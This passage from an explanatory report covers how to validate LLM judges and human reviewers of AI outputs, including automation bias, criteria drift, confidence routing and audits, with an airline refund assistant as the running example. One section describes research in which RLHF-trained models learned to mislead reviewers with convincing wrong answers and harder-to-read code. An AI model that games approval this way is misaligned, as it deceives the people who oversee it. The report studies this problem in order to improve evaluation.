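Missing evidence can also make a judge too strict. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge saw only a customer's goal and the support assistant's final answer. Its false-alarm rate was 33%, even though its instructions said that being unable to see the steps was not evidence of failure. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues for judges that can gather evidence themselves, for example by rereading files or querying a database. With this ability, the airline's judge could check whether a refund had gone out, but the airline would have to test whether the judge looked up the right booking.

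The record of an agent's run can lose evidence without anyone noticing before it reaches a judge. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, published by Xia, Lu and colleagues in November 2026, describes a pipeline that converted recorded runs into text for a judge. The conversion program copied the agents' messages but omitted their tool calls, the structured instructions that carry out actions such as cancelling a booking. Many steps contained only tool calls, so 53 of the 60 steps that the judges had to assess were blank.

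The judges could answer that they were unable to decide, and when the text ended at the step in question, Claude Opus 5 did so at least once in two attempts on every blank step. The other four judges often called blank steps mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in both attempts on 20 of the 26 blank steps that were mistakes (77%) and 22 of the 27 that were correct (81%), so its 77% catch rate does not show that it could tell the two apart. After the researchers restored the tool calls, Luna's false alarms fell from 23 to 7 of the 30 correct steps, and the number of mistakes that Opus caught rose from 2 to 20 of 30.

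The pipeline's safeguards had passed the incomplete text. Each file matched its hash, a digital fingerprint that shows whether a file has changed, because the text was already incomplete when the pipeline recorded the hash. Two checking programs, produced by different writers from the same plan, also reported no problems. When the researchers planted faults, both programs accepted a tool result that had no matching call.

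Xia and colleagues propose four tests:

1. Convert a step that consists only of a tool call, and compare the text with the original record.
2. Break each requirement on purpose, and see whether the checking program notices.
3. Make a check fail, and confirm that nothing from the failed run reaches the judge.
4. Change a file after its last check, and confirm that the pipeline refuses to use it.

The tests need no paid model because a simple program that records what it reads can replace the judge. With new controls in place, the pipeline stopped 18 of 19 planted faults before the program read anything, and the other fault, an outdated script, never ran. The researchers designed both the controls and the faults around this one pipeline, which they chose because they already knew about the missing calls. They have not yet tried the tests on other pipelines.

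Even a judge with the full record can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) therefore scores judges on the reasons they give for flagging a document. If the airline's judge fails a reply that grants a forbidden refund, but only because the reply is curt, it will pass a polite reply that grants the same refund.

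## Experiments on how well people review AI outputs

The proposal to keep people on critical review depends on people catching errors that the automated graders miss. Researchers test this by giving reviewers outputs with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers often miss more than half, and seeing a machine's wrong answer can make them miss more.

### How many errors reviewers catch

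A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues comes close to the airline's situation. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors properly, which suggests a catch rate of only 25% to 35%. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. The study does not show how many mistakes the doctors would have made in replies they wrote themselves.

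The catch rate depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. With the company's table on the screen, people caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits. They caught about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, such as one for the wrong year. But they caught only 31% of errors that required applying the written rules about which emissions count.

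People also rejected correct figures. One table required them to know that there are two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% handled it correctly. These percentages come from very few tables, so another set might give quite different numbers. Still, the pattern is a problem for the airline. A supervisor will probably notice a refund of $900 that should have been $90, but code can catch that too. The airline needs supervisors mainly for cases that depend on how a rule applies, and errors in those cases resemble the ones that most of Beck and colleagues' participants missed.

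### Convincing wrong answers

Some training methods make errors harder to see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward a model for outputs that people approve of, usually by training a second model to predict that approval. The model can therefore earn the reward with outputs that only seem right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested how this affects reviewers. The researchers used RLHF to train two small models, both long obsolete, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five people judged the answers and ten students judged the programs, without knowing whether each output came from before or after the training.

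The training raised the reviewers' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the outputs. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the reviewers' catch rate fell sharply:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Reading questions, predicted votes from Chatbot Arena | 53% | 30% |
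| Programs, passing two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

Reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. After training, its wrong programs often passed every test a reviewer wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made reviewers more dependent on those tests. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540), so laziness does not explain the errors they missed.

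When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, so the problem came from rewarding approval rather than from training itself. An airline that keeps rewriting its assistant's instructions until supervisors approve more replies could create a weaker version of the same problem.

The reading results probably exaggerate the danger for careful review. Reviewers had three minutes per question, too little time to properly read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it, which is closer to real work, but there were only ten of them. Even so, the result fits Li's finding that automated judges accepted more failed bug fixes from more capable agents. As models improve, reviewers who could spot the clumsy errors of older models may miss the errors of newer ones.

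### Seeing the machine's answer first

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. A supervisor makes the first kind by refusing a valid refund because the judge called it forbidden, and the second by passing a forbidden refund because the judge passed it. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, can cause the same mistakes even in a reviewer who doesn't particularly trust the machine.

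Expertise helps people catch AI errors, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

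Teaching people about AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors' top diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other doctors. Since only half of the recommendations had planted errors, the drop in accuracy on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

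Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with none. Some of the fall therefore comes from losing useful help, and neither experiment shows how much better the doctors would have done alone than with wrong advice. A harmful effect isn't inevitable either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

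### Blind labels and assisted labels

Having people confirm or correct a machine's grades seems like an easy way to get human reference labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested a version of this with 410 people, who marked which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, appeared in excerpts from community conversations in New York. Some worked without suggestions, and others first saw GPT-4's suggested labels. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

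When people couldn't see GPT-4's suggested labels, they chose 40% of them by majority vote. When they could see the suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, whether or not the screen said they came from an AI. The share of suggested labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. A team that measured only agreement among its reviewers would have thought the suggestions had made the labels more reliable.

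The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels people made without suggestions and 0.79 against labels they made with them. People took longer with suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without, though they also had to rate the suggestions.

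The themes were open to interpretation, so some of the suggestions may have led people to better labels, but the experiment can't show whether they did. Either way, people can't use labels influenced by a judge to measure that judge's accuracy or correct its scores. In the earlier example, supervisors found that the judge had wrongly passed 8% of a sample and wrongly failed 2%, which lowered its 90% pass rate to 84%. If they had seen the judge's verdicts first and accepted half of its mistakes, they would have found 4% and 1%, and the corrected rate would have been 87%. If they had accepted all of its mistakes, they would have found none and left the rate at 90%.

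Blind grading can show how little a person and a machine agree. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a system that automatically decides whether a new version of an LLM application can be released. Two people graded 60 of its test cases blind, 20 that the system had failed and 40 that it had passed. The published agreement figures imply that one person failed six of the system's 20 failures and six of its 40 passes, while the other failed two of the 20 and four of the 40. The second person's failures are 10% of each group, so the system's verdicts did not help predict that person's.

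It is unclear whether the system or the people were right. The system also checks things a person may not be able to see from a reply, such as the route a request takes through the software. But a team can investigate such a disagreement only if it knows about it, and two people who had seen "fail" next to those 20 cases might have found reasons to agree.

### Attitude, pay, time and fatigue

Beck and colleagues also asked 1,230 of their participants about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. The more sceptical ones were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. This correlation held after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but sceptics may differ in other ways. An airline might therefore be wise to include reviewers from outside the team that built the assistant.

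Offering a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small, but motivation may not have been the obstacle, since a bonus can't help people who don't understand the rules. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy overall, although slower participants did better once the researchers controlled for other factors.

The form did affect reviews when it required participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. The abstract presents this as harmful, but overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68% against 66%), and a fuller analysis found no difference. Whether the requirement does harm depends on which mistake is worse. For the airline, missing a forbidden refund is worse than rereading a good reply, so it should avoid a form that asks supervisors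 for a written explanation only when they disagree with the judge.

There is less evidence about fatigue. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* lists fatigue among the main problems in human grading and warns that long sessions can change how people rate. But participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment checked only ten tables, at under a minute each on average, and those in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment spent about 35 minutes on the whole task. These sessions were too short to show much about how well a supervisor would review the two-hundredth transcript of the day. Beck and colleagues also planted errors in four of every seven figures they scored, and a supervisor who sees one bad reply in a hundred may well be less alert than their participants were.

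### When AI help improves review

AI can also help the reviewer, for example by finding evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. The researchers varied how much of this people saw, and compared results on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker was right on about 60% of these, and people working alone on 69%.

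Showing people the search results and quotations, but not the reasoning or verdict, raised their accuracy to 73%. People did better with this evidence than without it when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right (79% against 71%), and no worse when it was wrong (64% against 62%). Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but people did significantly worse than they would have alone when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

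The assistance stopped helping as reviewers improved. In a later round, reviewers from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the difficult sentences, showing them the evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing them everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made them less accurate. A team that tests a review tool on new staff should therefore test it again a few months later.

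These results are consistent with a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Jain and colleagues, which found that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Combinations are more likely to succeed when people start out better than the AI, or when the AI does only part of the task, such as finding the evidence. Jain and colleagues also describe OpenAI's 2024 study of CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. The model outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

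Warnings can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors, planted deliberately. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on how three models from different families rated the recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the doctors who didn't see these warnings (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

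The trial does not show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light produced the effect. It may also overstate how well the traffic light works, because other models can probably recognise a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves. All nine models on Kohli's panel sometimes made the same mistake, and in such a case the light would be green and the doctor would get no warning of the error.

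AI reviewers can also examine material that people don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several credited AI reviewers with finding problems in a paper's code, and one commented that a human reviewer would not have opened the code. These comments don't measure how often AI reviewers catch such problems. Such findings are also hard to check. One scientist thought that an AI reviewer was right but had not read all the code, and another checked a finding with a second AI tool.

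### Standards that change during grading

In the experiments so far, the errors were defined before the review began. But for many qualities, people work out what counts as an error while they grade, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They asked nine practitioners to build automated checks for a system that picked out well-known people, companies and other names from tweets and described each in a sentence. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and software chose the checks that best matched their marks.

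The practitioners changed their standards in two ways. They added criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they had not foreseen, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had said "#Nike", a question that had not come up before. One practitioner knowingly gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

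*Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar difficulty among eight practitioners who wrote criteria for judging news headlines. One struggled because the tool asked for the criteria before showing any headlines. Both studies are small and used simple tasks, but the difficulty is likely to be worse for tasks such as replying to a bereaved customer. The airline's supervisors might start with a rule that replies should be sympathetic. After reading twenty replies, they might notice that the assistant keeps promising that a supervisor will "do everything possible" and decide that this raises false hopes, a problem they would not have thought to include in the rubric at the start.

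Once people have found the problem, the airline can add a criterion and a few examples to the rubric, and the judge can apply them to every later reply. People don't have to write the criteria from scratch, since eight of the nine practitioners found that GPT-4 suggested criteria they wanted. Shankar and colleagues also compared checks built from criteria that a person had chosen with checks from a fully automatic system. On product descriptions, four checks built from the chosen criteria caught 73% of bad outputs, while nine checks from the automatic system caught 49%. On summaries of medical calls, both methods caught only a third. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples in which an automatically refined rubric catches factual errors that a vaguer one missed.

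However, longer rubrics can also introduce errors. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) shows that unnecessary criteria can give a wrong answer a higher score than a right one. A judge may also fail to apply a revised criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 health conversations, which should have flipped every verdict, but only 16.8% flipped in tests with Google's Gemma and 32.2% in tests with Meta's Llama. A small, old model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but the airline should still confirm that a new criterion changes the judge's verdicts.

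A harder objection is that the rubric contains only what people have noticed so far. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because they depend on the outputs, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. They compare this to courts refining the law as new cases arrive. They recommend putting good and bad examples in the AI judge's instructions, but add that people may have to grade again or rethink their criteria whenever the outputs change.

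Drift can also be a lowering of standards. A grader who starts accepting "most" instead of "all" may be sensibly correcting a rule that was too strict, or may be tired and getting used to the model's faults. The grades look the same in both cases, and an automated judge trained on them will apply the new standard either way, so somebody has to decide whether the change was justified. This is a strong reason to keep people defining quality, but they don't need to grade every output. They need to read enough new outputs after each substantial change to notice what the rubric lacks, and to record why they changed it.

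### When human review is more than a signature

The way the airline organises its reviews can greatly affect how many bad replies its supervisors find. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 replies, of which 100 are bad. The airline's original judge catches 60 of them and passes 895 replies, including the other 40 bad ones. At five minutes each, supervisors need about 75 hours to read those 895. If they catch half of what the judge missed, they find 20 more bad replies, or one every 3.7 hours. If seeing the word "pass" on the screen makes them less careful and they catch only a tenth, they find four, or one every 19 hours or so. The airline may then be worse off than with no review, because it believes that somebody has checked the replies.

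The easiest safeguard is to have supervisors record their own grade before they see the judge's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance, and Pan and colleagues' tool similarly shows people how far they agree with the judge only after they have graded. Supervisors also need the refund policy and the record of what the assistant did, as well as its final reply. If they want help from an AI, it should show them the relevant clause and the booking, and give its verdict only after they have graded.

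The airline should also measure its reviewers' catch rate, as it would a judge's, by mixing replies with known errors into their normal workload. The rate at which supervisors overrule the judge is a poor substitute, because it could be low when the judge is excellent or when nobody is reading. The planted errors have to resemble the ones that matter, since reviewers who catch swapped digits may still miss a misapplied rule. The airline also needs many of them, because if a supervisor catches 10 out of 20, the catch rate is 50% but the 95% interval runs from about 27% to 73%. It therefore makes sense to pool results across supervisors and weeks.

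Finally, reviewers have to be able to act on what they find. For example, a supervisor who finds that the assistant is paying refunds it shouldn't needs the authority to hold back the release and enough time before launch to do so.

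## Tests of ways to choose which outputs people review

The airline's supervisors can't read every reply, so the number of errors they find depends on which replies they are given as well as on how carefully they read. A team can choose those replies by five main rules:

| Rule | What the supervisors read | Errors it can find | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Replies the judge is least sure about | Mistakes on difficult or borderline cases | Confident mistakes |
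| Disagreement | Replies on which two or more judges differ | Mistakes that only some judges make | Mistakes that all the judges make |
| High stakes | Replies involving payments or a death in the family | Costly mistakes, however confident the judge | Costly mistakes in replies that looked routine |
| Novelty | Requests unlike those people have already graded | Mistakes on new kinds of request | Mistakes on familiar requests |
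| Random sampling | A fixed share of replies, chosen by chance | A few of each common kind of mistake | Most individual mistakes |

### Accepting only confident verdicts

A judge's confidence is usually the probability it gives that its own verdict is right. The judge is well calibrated if these probabilities match its accuracy, so that it is right on about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence. Many judges are overconfident, so a team can't assume that at least 90% of the verdicts above a 90% confidence threshold will be right.

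Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, describe a way to set the threshold so that it guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. Their judges pick the better of two responses. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate confidence. The judge sees a few examples of one person's past choices and predicts what that person would choose in a new case. It repeats this for up to five people, and the average predicted probability is its confidence.
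2. Collect human labels. The main experiments used 500 labelled comparisons.
3. Set the threshold. The team starts with a very strict one, such as 0.999, and gradually loosens it. At each level, it counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the labelled cases above the threshold, and calculates an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate. It stops before this limit exceeds the highest rate it will accept.
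4. Abstain below the threshold. The case then goes to a stronger model with its own threshold. If no model is confident enough, the case gets no verdict, and the team can send it to a person.

The guarantee depends on the upper limit in the third step. Suppose the airline's judge is above a certain threshold on 300 labelled replies and wrong on nine of them (3%). The upper 90% confidence limit is about 4.7%, so the airline could use the threshold if it accepts 5% errors, but not if it accepts only 4%.

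Jung and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random divisions of each dataset into labelled and test cases, aiming to reach a target rate of agreement with people in at least 90% of them. On real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. The method reached a target of 85% in 91% of divisions and gave a verdict on 63% of cases. On summaries, it reached a target of 90% in 91% of divisions and gave a verdict on 56% of cases. The models tested are obsolete, but the method works with any judge.

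Simpler thresholds often missed the 85% target. When the researchers took GPT-4's stated confidence at face value, GPT-4 almost never reached the target on the chatbot conversations. When they chose the threshold from the observed disagreement rate, without the upper limit, it reached the target in only 54% of divisions.

People also agreed less on the cases that the judges abstained on. Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each of 600 chatbot comparisons. On average, 90% of people chose the majority answer when the method had given a verdict, compared with 82% when it had abstained. One supervisor's opinion may therefore not be enough to decide on a reply that the judge was unsure about, so the airline could give some of these replies to two supervisors.

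### When future cases differ from the labelled ones

The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. *SCOPE* (2026), which proposes a similar method, warns that changes in the benchmark, the prompts or the models' behaviour may weaken the guarantee. Jung and colleagues tested one such change by taking the labelled cases from one group of chatbots and the test cases from another. Their method still reached its targets in more than 90% of the divisions into labelled and test cases.

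That is encouraging for a team that often changes models, but both groups of chatbots came from the same collection of conversations. A threshold set on an older version can't allow for subtler failures in a new one, like those in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes earlier evidence that calibration worsens when the data change, and that such guarantees fail unless the team verifies them again. The airline should therefore check its threshold against fresh labels after any substantial update.

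The guarantee also applies only to the accepted verdicts as a whole. If the judge is right on 97% of 9,000 accepted replies, it could still be wrong on half of the 100 that concern bereavement. The airline could set a separate threshold for those replies if it had enough labelled bereavement cases.

### Newer tests of confidence routing

A judge may be unsure because it lacks a fact it could look up. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge that is unsure whether an answer is correct searches the web and grades the answer again. It flags the case for a person only if it is still unsure. When the researchers allowed up to 20% errors, one judge could settle about 45% of answers to a set of trivia questions without searching.

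The researchers did not have people review the flagged cases. Their proof covers only a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the main method tries many pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most verdicts. This search can make the guarantee too optimistic, so they also report a stricter version that corrects for it.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence routing with current models. The first judge was JEV, the cheap decision model that Rao and Callison-Burch also studied, and the second was OpenAI's GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers, JEV's verdict stood if its confidence was at least 90%, a threshold the researchers had set in advance. The other 31.5% of pairs went to GPT-6. They contained 85% of JEV's errors, so only about 2% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. Together, the two models were right on 93.4% of pairs at 41% of the cost of using GPT-6 alone,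 which was right on 92.5%. The experiment shows that confidence can be used to find errors, but not how many of those errors people would correct, because the second judge was a model.

The right threshold varied greatly between tasks. JEV could settle every case on one benchmark but only 10% on another while staying within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy. Choosing a threshold by its observed accuracy on about 100 labelled cases gave Li and colleagues roughly a 45% chance of losing more than two points of accuracy. Using a lower confidence limit instead, much as Jung and colleagues do, cut that chance to about 5%.

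A confidence threshold that suits one judge may not suit another. On the two main sets of paired answers, 12% to 21% of JEV's errors came with at least 90% confidence, compared with 53% to 68% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A team that used Gemini as its judge and had people review only the verdicts below 90% confidence would have missed more than half of Gemini's errors.

Confidence was also less useful when a wrong answer was well presented. When JEV was at least 90% confident, its error rate was 1.5% if the better answer was more elaborately written and 7.9% if the worse answer was more elaborately written. On general responses that the judges had to check without a source, JEV agreed with the human labels only 54% of the time, but its average confidence was 91%. Its confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold would have helped identify its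 errors.

### How much rating work a model can take over

*Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model could do 9% to 33% of the human work on ten rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary of code is accurate. Two to 11 people had rated each item. The researchers replaced one person's rating with GPT-4's and checked whether agreement among the raters changed significantly.

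The savings vary mostly because the number of people who rated each item varied by task. Replacing one of three ratings saves 33% of the work, while replacing one of 11 saves 9%. On seven of the ten tasks, GPT-4 could replace one rater on every item, so its confidence did not affect the saving. On the other three, it could replace one rater only on the 50% to 60% of items where it was most confident, which saved 16.5%, 25% and 30% of the work.

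One of those three tasks was deciding whether a code change had dealt with an automated warning. The leading models agreed poorly with people overall (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, compared with 0.80 between the two people), yet selection based on GPT-4's confidence marked half of the items as suitable for replacement. With 200 items, the study could have missed a real fall in agreement, which weakens this evidence.

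Ahmed and colleagues advise against removing all human raters. On most of the datasets, GPT-4 sometimes disagreed with the majority of raters even on the 10% of items where it was most confident. The study therefore supports using a model as one rater among several, but not relying on its grades alone, even when it is confident.

### The errors that confidence routing leaves behind

Suppose the airline's judge grades 10,000 replies. It is confident on 9,000 of them and right on 97% of those. It is unsure on the other 1,000 and right on 70%. Supervisors read the 1,000 unsure cases and correct 80% of the judge's errors in them.

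| | Confident | Unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge's errors | 270 | 300 | 570 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| Errors left | 270 | 60 | 330 |

This is a good use of the supervisors' time. At five minutes a reply, they spend about 83 hours and correct an error every 21 minutes. If they read 1,000 replies chosen at random instead, they would see only about 57 errors and correct about 46.

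But 270 of the 330 remaining errors are in replies that nobody read, so those errors would remain even if supervisors corrected every error among the unsure cases. Reading the other 9,000 replies would take 750 hours.

### Mistakes that a second judge repeats

A second judge could grade the confident cases, and people could read only the replies on which the two judges disagree. This would be much cheaper, but it would miss the mistakes that both judges make.

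Rao and Callison-Burch tested LLM judges on 84 of JEV's most confident errors, and 96% of the judges' verdicts repeated JEV's wrong answer. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 50% would have done so. The judges repeated JEV's errors most often where JEV was most confident, which is where a routing rule would accept its verdict without review. If a second judge repeated 96% of the 270 confident errors in the airline's example, comparing the two judges' verdicts would reveal only about 11 of them. Some of the 84 errors may have been matters of opinion, because human raters had also disagreed on most of those items that had several ratings.

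A second judge helped much more on the difficult problems in Li and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. Many of those problems involved logic, mathematics or code and had a definite answer that a stronger model could work out. A stronger model may help less when a criterion is vague and all the judges interpret it the same way, but differently from people.

Adding judges increases disagreement and the number of cases people must read. The nine judges on Kohli's panel were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on about 29 of them. If people reviewed every item on which the judges disagreed, they would read 681 items and still miss those errors.

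Disagreement among LLM judges is better at showing where the criteria are unclear. When two LLM judges in *CulturalRiddles* (2026) disagreed about whether an answer was correct, two people also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the judges agreed. But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. For example, both accepted 9% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends using disagreement among models to find borderline texts for people to review before the models label the full collection. Similarly, if the airline's judges disagree about whether a stiff expression of sympathy is acceptable, the supervisors could clarify the rubric before an LLM judge grades thousands of replies.

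### Choosing cases by stakes and novelty

A confidence threshold treats a clumsy sentence and a $900 payment as equally important. A better rule is to have a person review a reply if:

chance that the judge is wrong × chance that the reviewer corrects it × cost of the error > cost of the review

Suppose five minutes of a supervisor's time costs $3. For the confident replies, the chance of correcting an error is 3% × 80% = 2.4%, so a review is worthwhile if the error would cost more than $125. For the unsure replies, the chance is 30% × 80% = 24%, so the threshold falls to $12.50. The airline should therefore have people check a $900 refund even when the judge is confident, but it can skip many replies where the judge is unsure only about a comma.

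*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar formula on 720 constructed answers, half of them wrong, with time to review only 144. Random review left 80% of the wrong answers unread. Ranking answers by estimated risk of error left about 60% unread, the lowest possible figure, because 144 reviews can cover only 40% of the 360 wrong answers. A ranking that also considered severity and how easily a reviewer could correct the error left 60% unread too, but it selected about 102 errors that could be corrected directly from the evidence, compared with 43 for the ranking by risk alone.

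However, this ranking left more of the severe errors unread, because many of them were hard to correct. It would suit a company that wants to fix answers before customers see them. A release test is meant to find faults in the assistant, so the airline should give less weight to how easily supervisors can correct each reply. The experiment had no human reviewers, and Park and colleagues set the severity of each type of error themselves.

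The choice of high-stakes cases should not depend on the judge's verdict. Code can select every conversation in which the assistant changed a booking or made a large payment. In Im's experiment, this rule would have sent human reviewers all 11 forbidden changes that the judge passed. Selecting by subject is less reliable, because a customer may write "we buried Dad on Tuesday" without using the word "bereavement".

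New kinds of cases need review because nobody has tested the judge's confidence on them. If the airline introduces a new type of ticket, supervisors should read the first replies about it, even if the judge's confidence is high. Software can flag requests that are unlike the labelled ones, but many of those it flags will be ordinary questions in unusual words. It will miss familiar requests whose correct answer has changed, so supervisors should also review replies after any change to the refund policy.

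### Random audits of confident verdicts

Of the five rules, only random sampling lets supervisors estimate how many errors the others miss. Checking a random 300 of the airline's 9,000 confident cases would take supervisors 25 hours, and they should find about nine errors if they catch every error in the sample. Nine errors in 300 gives a 95% interval for the error rate of about 1.4% to 5.6%, so the full 9,000 could contain about 125 to 505 errors. If the supervisors notice only 80% of the errors, they will find about seven and the estimate will be too low.

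The audit corrects very few of the 270 errors directly, but it can reveal a pattern. If five of the nine errors involve customers who pasted an email from a supposed supervisor, the airline can search all 9,000 replies for pasted emails and add the case to its regression suite.

A small audit can be falsely reassuring. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) is a study of software that extracts information from clinical trial plans. Experts confirmed 35 of the 40 model decisions with the lowest confidence and all 24 in a random sample of the rest. Finding no errors in 24 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%, which is close to the 12.5% in the low-confidence group. The audit was therefore too small to show that the more confident decisions were more accurate.

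A team can also sample some kinds of output more heavily than others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having an LLM rate everything and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of output where the LLM predicts people's ratings poorly. The team then has to allow for the different sampling rates when estimating the overall error rate. In the airline's example, supervisors who catch every error would find 300 in the 1,000 unsure cases and about nine in the 300 audited ones. Each audited case represents 30 confident ones, so the estimated total is 300 + 9 × 30 = 570 errors in 10,000 verdicts, or 5.7%. Dividing the 309 errors found by the 1,300 replies read would overestimate the rate at 24%.

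Random audits often miss rare mistakes. If ten of the 9,000 confident verdicts approve forbidden payments, a random sample of 300 has only about a 29% chance of including at least one. Reviewing every payment would find them much more reliably.

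## Case reports: what people found when they checked automated results

Several organisations have rechecked results that an automated test had already settled and published what they found. Their reports show that a kind of failure happens, and often why, but they can't show how common it is, because people mostly investigate results that look odd and mostly publish when they find something. The findings also depend on whether people recheck failures, which turns up good work that a grader marked wrong, or passes, which turns up bad work that it marked right.

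### Correct work marked wrong

CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research by running the researchers' code. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it. Anthropic says one of its researchers looked into the score and found several faults in the test. The grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". Some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness, so nobody could have reproduced the exact result. After people fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold (the software that supplies its tools and instructions), the score rose to 95%.

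Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, put the effect of the overly strict number matching at 17%. If they mean percentage points, it explains only about a third of the 53-point rise, and much of the rest probably came from the new scaffold. Regrading the old outputs would have exposed the strict matching but not the effect of poor tools, because a model with poor tools produces answers that really are wrong. Finding that problem requires someone to look at how the model was working.

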